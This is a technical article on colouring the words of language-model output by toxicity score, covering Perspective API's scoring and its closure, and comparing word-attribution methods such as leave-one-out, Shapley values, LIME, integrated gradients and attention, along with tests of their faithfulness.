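# Token-level highlighting of toxicity in language model outputs

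## Toxicity classifiers, tokens and scores

Token-level toxicity highlighting colours each word, or piece of a word, in a language model's output according to how toxic or harmful a scoring system rates it. The coloured display is called an overlay, and the language model that wrote the text is called the generator. The scores often come from a second model, a toxicity classifier, which takes a text and returns a number. An overlay shows a moderator where to look in a long answer, whereas a filter that rejects the answer gives only one score for all of it. The meaning of a colour depends on how its score was computed.

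### Tokens, and writing one token at a time

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes. A program called a tokeniser first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Frequent words tend to have their own entry. The tokeniser usually has to build rare words, misspellings and insults with a digit in place of a letter from shorter entries, called word pieces. For example, "idiot" may be a single token while "idi0t" takes three. Two models with different vocabularies can split the same sentence in different places.

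The generator takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a response x₁ … xₙ to a prompt c is the product, over every position t, of P(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁). Because each token is sampled, the same prefix can lead to different continuations. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentence beginnings that a toxicity classifier had rated non-toxic, gave them to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For 48% of these beginnings, at least one continuation was toxic.

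A toxicity classifier can split text differently from the generator. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees et al., 2022) describes a classifier with no fixed vocabulary. It takes raw bytes, the numbers in which computers store characters, and learns during training how to combine them in blocks of one to four. This makes it more robust to unusual spellings, but its blocks do not line up with the generator's tokens, so a tool that colours the generator's text has to map between the two.

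### From human ratings to a single number

That classifier belongs to Perspective API, a free online comment-scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. According to the service's documentation, which the moderation project ModsysML reproduces, three to ten crowd workers tag each comment in the training data as toxic or not, and the share who tag it as toxic becomes its label. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6.

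The network that Lees and colleagues describe turns a text into a row of vectors, one per position. It then keeps only the vector at the first position, passes it through a further layer and multiplies it by learned weights to get a number z. The score is s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Training compares s with the label y through the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

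The slope of this loss with respect to z is s − y. Training therefore lowers a score that is above the label and raises one that is below it. For a group of comments that the network cannot tell apart, these adjustments cancel when s equals their average label. If the labels are rater shares, a well-trained network's score approximates the proportion of raters who would tag the text as toxic. This score applies to the whole text, and the calculation yields no values for individual tokens.

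### What a score of 0.8 means

The score has the same meaning in Perspective's documentation. According to a passage that a user quoted on GitHub, the comment "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". Google's technical specification of the service defines a probability score as a "level of confidence in the attribute label". Under either definition, the score does not measure how bad a comment is, so a mild rudeness that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

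Some products do score severity. *Score definitions*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for a content filter, describes a score for how strongly a text matches a harmful category and states that it does not measure the model's certainty. An overlay can show a severity score of 0.8 and a certainty score of 0.8 in the same dark red.

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores support even the "8 out of 10" reading. Gehman and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, adjusting its raw outputs to match the frequencies in a reference set. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the reference set was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mixture that no real stream of text resembles. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the text is toxic. If the same classifier is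 used on a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, and everything else is equal, the odds fall by a factor of nineteen to about 0.21 to one, or a probability of roughly 17%.

Perspective's scores also match human ratings poorly. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) had five people rate each comment. Only 37% of comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9 had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse, and above 0.9 the figure was 51%. These percentages do not apply to ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments likely to divide people, and "moderately toxic" is a stricter threshold than any toxicity at all. But some individual scores were clearly wrong. "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. Among the comments the researchers examined that Perspective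 scored well above the raters, most contained profanity that the raters did not mind.

Most users set a threshold above which they label a text toxic. Gehman and colleagues use 0.5. The documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists, and 0.9 or 0.95 for engineers who filter training data. The same text, scored 0.75 by the same classifier, can therefore count as toxic in one study but not in another.

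### Toxicity and other kinds of harm

Toxic language is rude, hateful or threatening. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. It also lists other attributes that are scored separately, including insult, threat, profanity and severe toxicity. The definition suits comment sections, where the harm lies largely in how people address one another.

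Language model output can be polite and still harmful. Clear instructions for stealing a car may contain no rude words, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to score them high. Guard models, which are classifiers that judge prompts and responses against a safety policy, cover a wider range of harms. The categories in Amazon's filter include violence and misconduct as well as hate and insults, and the filter separately scores attempts to trick the model through its prompt. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models with openly available weights, take the policy as written text at run time, so an operator can change what counts as harmful without retraining the model. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and a reader who has not seen the policy can learn little from a score.

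### Four quantities behind one colour

An overlay may show one of four things. An attribution score is the share of the whole text's score that an explanation method assigns to a token. A span label records whether the token is in a stretch of text marked as toxic by people or by a model trained on their marks. A running judgement is a score for the text up to and including the token. A forecast is an estimate, at that token, of how harmful the text will become if the generator continues.

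These measures can disagree on the same word. In "Nobody here thinks you are an idiot", a classifier that relies on keywords may give "idiot" a large attribution score, while annotators who understand the reassurance leave it unmarked. In a polite reply that opens with "Certainly. To start the car without its key, first", no annotator would mark "first" as toxic. A guard model's running score may already be rising at that word because the reply has begun to comply, and a forecast may be higher still because the instructions come next. Each number can be accurate for the quantity it measures, so an overlay is almost unreadable without a legend identifying that quantity.

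### Perspective API as the standard, and its closure

For nearly a decade, toxicity researchers who scored whole texts usually used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. It serves as a baseline for comparison with other detectors in 83 of them, grades the output of language models in 61, measures online discussion in 50, and filters training data in 29; the other 18 are critiques. *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman and colleagues, introduced the usual method for grading language models, which HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, adopted. Gehman and colleagues first compared Perspective's scores with their own ratings. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents by human writers but 0.65 on 100 texts by GPT-2, so the tool was weaker on the model-generated text that later studies used it to grade.

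Perspective returned a summary score for a whole comment and could also return span scores, each with a start and an end position in the text. The documentation describes these as one score per sentence, available only for longer comments and some attributes. Perspective never offered word-level scores, so anyone who wanted to colour single words had to get them indirectly, for instance by sending altered copies of a text and comparing the results. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that HELM used the first span score where *RealToxicityPrompts* used the summary score, one of several differences that made their published figures incomparable. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from the documentation, so an insult after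 that point could not have raised the score.

The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration.

Prompted by the closure, Hartmann and colleagues review how the tool was used. One of their findings relevant to overlays is that claims often went beyond what the tool could support. Researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, sometimes without acknowledging the mismatch. When others tested the scores against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the best achievable F1 was 0.33. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

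The other finding is that scores changed as Jigsaw updated the model, which it did without version numbers and often without notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of prompts above the 0.5 threshold dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. A sentence opening about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Many of these changes look like corrections, but they also reordered published results. When the researchers rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in HELM, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the benchmark's main toxicity measure, although its texts were the same.

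An overlay from 2020 that coloured the football club's name red may have accurately reflected the classifier's behaviour at the time, but nobody outside Jigsaw can now check, because the service never gave access to earlier versions. From January 2027 outsiders will not be able to query the last version either. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, all collected between May and August 2026. Each record contains scores for six attributes, the time of the query and an identifier for finding the original text. Researchers can use the archive to look up how the final model scored a given comment as a whole, but they cannot use it to rebuild an overlay made by deleting words and scoring what remained, because it does not include the altered copies.

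Rerunning the method on another classifier produces a new overlay. The most likely substitute is Detoxify, an open model trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify's scores and Perspective's on a collection of tweets. Two classifiers whose scores correlate that closely on whole texts can still respond to different words within them.

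## Dividing a whole-text score among its words

An explanation method gives each word a share of the classifier's score for the whole text, called an attribution score. It computes these shares either by running the classifier on altered copies of the text or by tracing the calculation inside the classifier.

Even a two-word text shows how far the results can differ. Suppose a classifier gives "stupid idiot" a score of 0.95, "stupid" alone 0.90, "idiot" alone 0.92 and an empty text 0.05. These numbers are invented, but any classifier that reacts strongly to single insults will produce similar ones. Together the two words raise the score by 0.90, and either word alone raises it almost as much.

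### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records the fall in the score:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

One method erases each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's score drops. Word i gets the attribution score φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), where f(x) is the classifier's score for the text x and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each erased word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this idea to film reviews in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measuring how erasing a word changed the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label.

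In the example, deleting "stupid" leaves "idiot", so "stupid" gets 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. Deleting "idiot" leaves "stupid", so "idiot" gets 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. An overlay built from these numbers would leave the text almost uncoloured, although the classifier scores it at 0.95. This happens because leave-one-out deletes only one word at a time, and either insult alone is enough to keep the score high.

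Part of the shortfall arises because a score cannot exceed 1, which leaves a second insult little room to raise it. The number z, from which the classifier computes its score, has no upper limit. The two words raise z by 5.89, and their leave-one-out scores measured in z, 0.50 and 0.75, add up to 21% of that rise instead of 9%. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) use this kind of scale in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, subtracting the classifier's raw output for "non-hate" from its raw output for "hate". Two overlays that apply the same method to the same classifier can therefore differ if one divides the score and the other divides z.

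### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the score. The method starts with all the words missing, adds them back one by one, and records how much each word changes the score. A word's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order of adding the words.

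Two words can be added in two orders. If "stupid" is added first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of 0.85, and "idiot" then adds 0.05. If "idiot" is added first, it adds 0.87, and "stupid" then adds 0.03. The average gains are (0.85 + 0.03)/2 = 0.44 for "stupid" and (0.05 + 0.87)/2 = 0.46 for "idiot". They sum to 0.90, the full rise in the score, and both words would now be strongly coloured.

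For n words the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of words that does not include i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those words are present. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before i in a random order.

This formula is attractive because it is provably the only rule that meets four conditions at once (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The shares sum to the total, words with interchangeable effects get equal shares, a word that never changes the score gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the shares for each. However, the proof takes f(S) as given. It does not specify what the classifier should receive in place of a missing word, and that choice can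 change every share.

The two methods also treat interactions between words differently. In the example, the words add 0.85 and 0.87 alone, or 1.72 in all, but only 0.90 together. The difference of −0.82 is their interaction, the part of the effect that comes from the words appearing together. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the words involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, so each word loses 0.41. Leave-one-out subtracts the full 0.82 from each word.

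Exact calculation requires a score for every subset of words, or 2ⁿ runs for n words. A 20-word text needs 1,048,576 runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 words. Longer texts need an approximation, such as sampling random orders, which gives an unbiased estimate with variance inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

### Fitting a line through altered copies

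LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the classifier with a simple formula that holds near one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many copies of the text with random words missing and has the classifier score each copy. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original, and then fits a linear formula

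g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

in which zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution score of word i. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may receive a coefficient.

LIME's scores depend heavily on the weights. Suppose LIME uses all four versions of the example and weights the full text at 1, each single word at 0.5 and the empty text at 0.1. With no penalty on the size of the coefficients, the best fit gives "stupid" 0.19 and "idiot" 0.21. Equal weights would give the Shapley values, 0.44 and 0.46, and a weight of nearly zero on the empty text would give almost the leave-one-out scores, 0.03 and 0.05. The fit that gives 0.19 and 0.21 is also poor. It predicts 0.60 for the empty text, where the classifier gives 0.05, because no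 linear model can match all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the estimate to the user.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights that make the fit return Shapley values for a text of any length. A copy with k of its n words present gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the line must match the scores of both exactly. In practice, their method, Kernel SHAP, fits the line to a sample of copies, so it needs far fewer than 2ⁿ runs. SHAP is now the usual name for this family of approximations.

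Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. An insult that appears three times therefore gets one score, and an overlay has to show all three in the same colour even if only one is aimed at the reader.

SHAP tools often score the classifier's tokens, which may be pieces of words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe, and sums the scores of all the pieces that overlap a word. This preserves the total of the SHAP scores. Summing leave-one-out scores can mislead, because deleting one piece of "idi0t" may leave a fragment that the classifier still recognises. The drops in the toxicity score from deleting each piece separately may then not add up to the drop from deleting the whole word.

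### Following the slope

All the methods so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they would have worked on Perspective API. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, which an open model provides. Inside the network, each token t becomes an embedding eₜ, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient of the score with respect to eₜ, written ∇ₜf, measures how fast the score changes when each of those numbers changes slightly.

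Gradient times input multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

φₜ = eₜ · ∇ₜf

This estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of words.

The assumption often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though x alone produced the rise. Toxicity scores also flatten near the top. The slope of the score with respect to z is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.95. This shrinks every word's number by the same factor, so rescaling could repair it. Rescaling can't repair the effect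 of flat stretches deeper in the network, because they affect only some of the words.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the flat spot by collecting slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline e′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the real text:

φₜ = (eₜ − e′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₜf(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

The scores sum to f(text) − f(baseline), as Shapley values do. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores sum to roughly f(text) − f(baseline), and to add points if they do not.

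The four scores in the example are not enough to calculate the integrated gradients result, because the method also uses the classifier's output on blends, such as a text that is 30% of the way from the baseline to "stupid idiot". If the output on blends followed the simplest formula that fits the four scores, integrated gradients would again give 0.44 and 0.46, but a network may not follow that formula. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the two methods can differ, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

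| Method | What a word's score measures | "stupid" | "idiot" | Cost for 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Fall in the score if only this word goes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 101 runs |
| LIME, weighted as above | Slope of a line fitted to altered copies | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1,000 to 5,000 runs |
| Shapley value | Average rise over all orders of adding words | 0.44 | 0.46 | 2¹⁰⁰ runs exactly, about 500 approximately |
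| Gradient times input | Slope at the finished text, extended to zero | depends on the network | depends on the network | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Slope collected on the way from the baseline | depends on the network | depends on the network | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) used 1,000 runs for LIME and 500 for SHAP, partly because these were common defaults.

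Which row is right depends on the question. A writer who wants to know whether cutting "stupid" would get a comment past a filter needs the leave-one-out score, 0.03. For a moderator who wants to know which words account for the 0.95, the Shapley values are more useful, because leave-one-out would make it look as if hardly any do. Such disagreements are common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

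In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on 20,000 online news comments and explained some of its decisions with SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP concentrated the score on a few explicit insults, while integrated gradients spread it over many words, including ordinary context. They compared only selected cases, not the whole test set, so the difference may not hold for other classifiers or settings.

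### Why attention weights are a different quantity

Most current text classifiers are transformers, networks in which each position repeatedly gathers information from the others. An attention weight sets how much of the information gathered at one position comes from another. For a classifier, the relevant position is usually a special marker at the start of the text, whose final vector produces the score. The weight it gives to token t is

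αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d),

where q is a vector computed from the marker, kₜ is one computed from token t, and d is their length. The network calculates these weights anyway, so displaying them costs nothing extra.

Wright and colleagues (2021) built RECAST, a toxicity highlighter that underlines each word with an opacity set by its attention weight, averaged over the parallel attention units, called heads, in the last layer. They chose attention over integrated gradients for its speed, because the tool had to update while the user typed. Attention took 0.099 seconds per batch of texts, and integrated gradients took 1.88. On 50 texts that the researchers marked by hand, the two methods matched the marks about equally well.

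Even when attention weights agree with human marks, they are not shares of the toxicity score. They are never negative and always sum to 1, so their total is the same for a harmless text as for a string of slurs. They also come from an intermediate step, and a token's contribution depends on the information being weighted and on what later layers do with it. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for a network with a single attention layer. If the final layer cancels the information a token carries, the token has no effect on the output through that route, however high its weight. Unlike attention weights, gradient and LIME scores take the final layer into account.

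A transformer also has many attention heads, and a tool has to combine them. Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can produce very different results for the same text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values on a few sample sentences. *RECAST* (2020), an earlier paper on the same highlighter, illustrates the problem with an example in which "moron" received little attention compared with "video" after a user replaced "idiotic" with "nonsensical".

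### What stands in for a missing word

Each attribution method compares the text with a baseline, a version in which something is absent, and the credit each word gets depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the running example is the word "stupid" instead of an empty text, the score rises by only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and "idiot" gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). They write that the results "answer different comparison questions".

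There are several ways to remove a word from a sentence to measure its effect. Deleting "idiot" from "You are an idiot" leaves "You are an", a fragment unlike most of the classifier's training data. Replacing it with "doctor" keeps the grammar, but the word's score then measures the effect of writing "idiot" instead of "doctor". Many tools insert a placeholder token meaning "unknown" or "masked". Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score is near zero whenever their network processes the placeholder much as it processes the word, so a poorly chosen placeholder can give a word that matters a score near zero.

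Lundberg and Lee define the score of an incomplete text as the average score over everything the missing words could have been, given the words that remain. In practice, their approximation treats the words as independent, which they are not, so it produces combinations that no one would write. Sundararajan and colleagues object to Shapley methods for this reason, since the classifier's output on such inputs may be arbitrary. Their own baseline for text, an embedding of all zeros, does not correspond to any real text. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural choice for a word with no importance. *Shapley in Context* (2026) questions whether a smooth path between embeddings respects the relations between words, and favors Shapley values because they treat a word as either present or absent.

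Kennedy and colleagues' method, Sampling and Occlusion, also varies the words around a phrase. It uses a language model to rewrite them in many plausible ways, replaces the phrase with padding tokens in each version, and averages the resulting drops in the score. This average estimates the phrase's contribution regardless of its immediate neighbours. The method suits their purpose of testing whether a hate-speech classifier reacts to words like "Muslim" in any context. It suits an overlay less well, because a reader usually wants to know how the word affected the score in this sentence.

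### Negation and negative scores

Suppose a second classifier, one that handles negation, scores "you are not an idiot" at 0.15. The score is 0.90 without "not", 0.05 without "idiot", and 0.04 without either. Leave-one-out gives "not" a value of 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.75. The Shapley values are −0.37 for "not" and 0.48 for "idiot", which sum to 0.11, the difference between the score with both words (0.15) and the score with neither (0.04).

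A negative score means that the word lowers the classifier's output, not that the word is kind. Readers need to see the negative score here to understand why the text's total is only 0.15 when "idiot" alone gets 0.48. A tool that coloured only positive scores would show a bright red word in a text that the classifier rates as harmless. Attention weights and methods that use only the size of a gradient have the same defect, because they cannot show that "not" lowers the score.

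A cruder classifier that ignores "not" might score the sentence at 0.90 with or without that word. "Idiot" would then get 0.86 and "not" would get 0. Both overlays colour "idiot" strongly, and a reader can tell the classifiers apart only by looking at "not" or at the whole-text score.

The sign also depends on which output the method explains. If a classifier has two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, explaining the "non-toxic" probability instead of the "toxic" one reverses the sign of every Shapley value. Some tools explain whichever label the classifier chose. *ToxVis* (Gunturi, Ding and Rho, 2023) colours words green if they support the predicted label and blue if they count against it, so in a post labelled "non-hateful", green marks evidence that the post is harmless. Dhara and Sheth list "away", "war" and "to" as the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores in a comment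 that their classifier correctly judged non-toxic. A reader who assumed that high scores mean toxicity would mistake evidence against toxicity for evidence of it.

Li and colleagues used negative scores to find a classifier's mistakes. They computed the scores for the correct label, so a negative score marked a word whose removal would have improved the prediction. Many of these were sentiment words whose usual meaning changed in context, such as "bonehead" in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

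### How a later word changes an earlier score

The classifier scores the text as a whole, so adding a word can change the share of every word before it. When the text is only "stupid", that word's score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. When "idiot" is added, the Shapley value of "stupid" drops to 0.44 and its leave-one-out score to 0.03, although the text has become slightly more toxic. A tool that shows attribution scores while a response is still being written therefore has to keep updating the highlighting of words already on the screen.

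The effect is larger when the later words change the meaning. A classifier that uses context may give "You are an idiot" a high score and then a much lower one when the sentence continues "is a cruel thing to say to a child". The word "idiot" loses part of its score, and the new words receive negative scores. The scores describe the text as it stands, so this is not an error, but the colour of an early word in a finished response depends on words generated after it.

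### Insults without insulting words, and insults in quotation

"I have met smarter furniture" contains no word that a filter would flag. Suppose a capable classifier scores it at 0.70, at 0.03 without "smarter", at 0.05 without "furniture", and at 0.02 without either. Leave-one-out gives "smarter" 0.67 and "furniture" 0.65. Their sum is 1.32, nearly twice the 0.68 to be explained, because removing either word destroys the insult, so each gets credit for all of it. With "stupid idiot", leave-one-out gave the words almost no credit. The Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.33, which add up correctly, but they mark two innocent words as moderately offensive, because a scheme with one number per word cannot represent an insult that lies in the comparison.

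Interaction scores can represent the effect that words have only in combination. For two words, the interaction is f(both) − f(first alone) − f(second alone) + f(neither). Here that is 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.64, which is nearly the whole effect. Sarpong and Commey describe general versions for both Shapley values and integrated gradients. Interaction scores are hard to display because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs. Kennedy and colleagues group words into phrases and score each phrase as a unit. The later version of RECAST lets a user select and replace a whole phrase, because its toxicity may not come from any single word.

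Many classifiers miss such insults, which leaves little score to divide among the words. Dhara and Sheth found weak, scattered attribution scores in toxic comments that their model had classified as harmless. Rescaling can hide how weak the scores are. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) rescale the scores in each text to sum to 1, then mark the tokens above a threshold as toxic. If two words raise a text's score by only 0.015 and 0.005, rescaling turns those values into 0.75 and 0.25, so the first word is strongly highlighted even though it barely affected the classifier's output.

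Quotation causes the opposite problem. In "He called her an idiot, and I told him to apologise", the speaker condemns the insult. If the classifier scores the sentence as toxic, "idiot" will probably carry most of the score, and the overlay will accurately reflect a mistaken score. In a real case, Kennedy and colleagues' classifier labelled a *New York Times* sentence as hate speech. The sentence was about how threatening many Africans find ethnic hatred that is "black against black".

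They also quote an opposite case, a post from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The writer reports that Donald Trump drew criticism for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes", then adds, "He was simply speaking the truth." The only offensive word is inside a quotation, and the sentence that endorses it has no offensive words. A classifier that reacts only to the slur would highlight the same word in red if the post had ended "He should be ashamed."

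## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the score

A reader who sees "shitholes" in red in that Gab post may conclude that the classifier relied on the word, or that the word makes the post offensive. Researchers test these two conclusions separately. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people would have marked.

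Suppose a badly trained classifier scores the comment "My gay neighbour is an idiot" at 0.90, and the score drops to 0.30 without "gay" but only to 0.80 without "idiot". Highlighting "gay" is faithful, because the score depends mostly on that word, but implausible, because a sensible annotator would not mark it. Highlighting "idiot" is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more harmful because it looks right and so hides the classifier's fault.

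### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human marks, defined two deletion tests that later work on hate speech adopted. Let R be the set of highlighted words and f the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

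Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the original score. In the example, highlighting "gay" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and highlighting "idiot" gives 0.10. If the classifier scores "gay" alone at 0.75 and "idiot" alone at 0.25, their sufficiencies are 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Neither test uses human marks, and both favour the implausible overlay, which highlights "gay".

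An overlay can pass one test and fail the other. The classifier that gave "stupid idiot" 0.95 gave "stupid" alone 0.90 and "idiot" alone 0.92. An overlay that highlights only "stupid" has a very good sufficiency of 0.05 but a very bad comprehensiveness of 0.03, because the score stays high with either word alone. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) notes that this is common in toxicity, where several reasons can each be important alone and redundant together.

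Attribution scores are graded, so the tester has to decide how many words count as highlighted. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring words as annotators marked on average. They also repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

Sarpong and Commey list a weaker test, which checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. Exact Shapley values pass by definition, so passing doesn't show whether each word got the right share.

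### The objection that deletion damages the text

Deleting the highlighted words leaves fragments such as "You are an", so the classifier's score may change because the text is unlike its training data and not because the insult is gone. This objection applies more strongly to sufficiency, which often requires the classifier to score a few words taken from different parts of a post.

One reply is to measure the effect of deleting words at random. DeYoung and colleagues did this by assigning random scores to words and running the same tests. On film reviews, deleting randomly chosen words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.058 on average, while deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered it by 0.187. Both procedures leave broken sentences, so most of LIME's effect probably comes from its choice of words.

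Another reply is the "Remove and Retrain" test, in which the researcher deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, the test inputs resemble its training data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use explanation methods on models they have no access to. Retraining also tests a different classifier from the one the highlights are meant to explain. If comments containing "idiot" usually contain a second insult, the new classifier can learn from that insult and perform as well as the old one, even though the old one relied on "idiot".

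A newer version of the tests disturbs each word in proportion to its score, which removes the need to choose how many words count as highlighted. However, a partly disturbed input is no more natural than a fragment. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports these "soft" measures alongside the original ones.

The objection matters when the fall in the score is used as evidence of how the classifier handled the original sentence, but not when someone only wants to know whether the shortened comment would pass a filter.

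Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. LIME fits its formula to copies of the text with words missing, and a deletion test measures the effect of removing words. Integrated gradients never uses a text with one word deleted. Part of LIME's advantage may therefore come from its similarity to the test.

### Accurate classifiers with unfaithful highlights

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. For posts with either of the first two labels, it includes the words that annotators highlighted to justify the label. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used the dataset to compare several classifiers on accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. Some were small neural networks, CNN-GRU and BiRNN, and others were based on BERT, a larger transformer. For two of the classifiers, the researchers also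 trained a version's attention weights to match the annotators' highlights.

For the deletion tests, the researchers highlighted the five words with the highest attention weights or LIME scores, because annotators had marked between five and six words on average. They measured plausibility partly with AUPRC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method ranks the words the annotators had marked above the others.

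| Classifier | Highlighting | Accuracy | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN with attention | attention | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN trained on human marks | attention | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | attention | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
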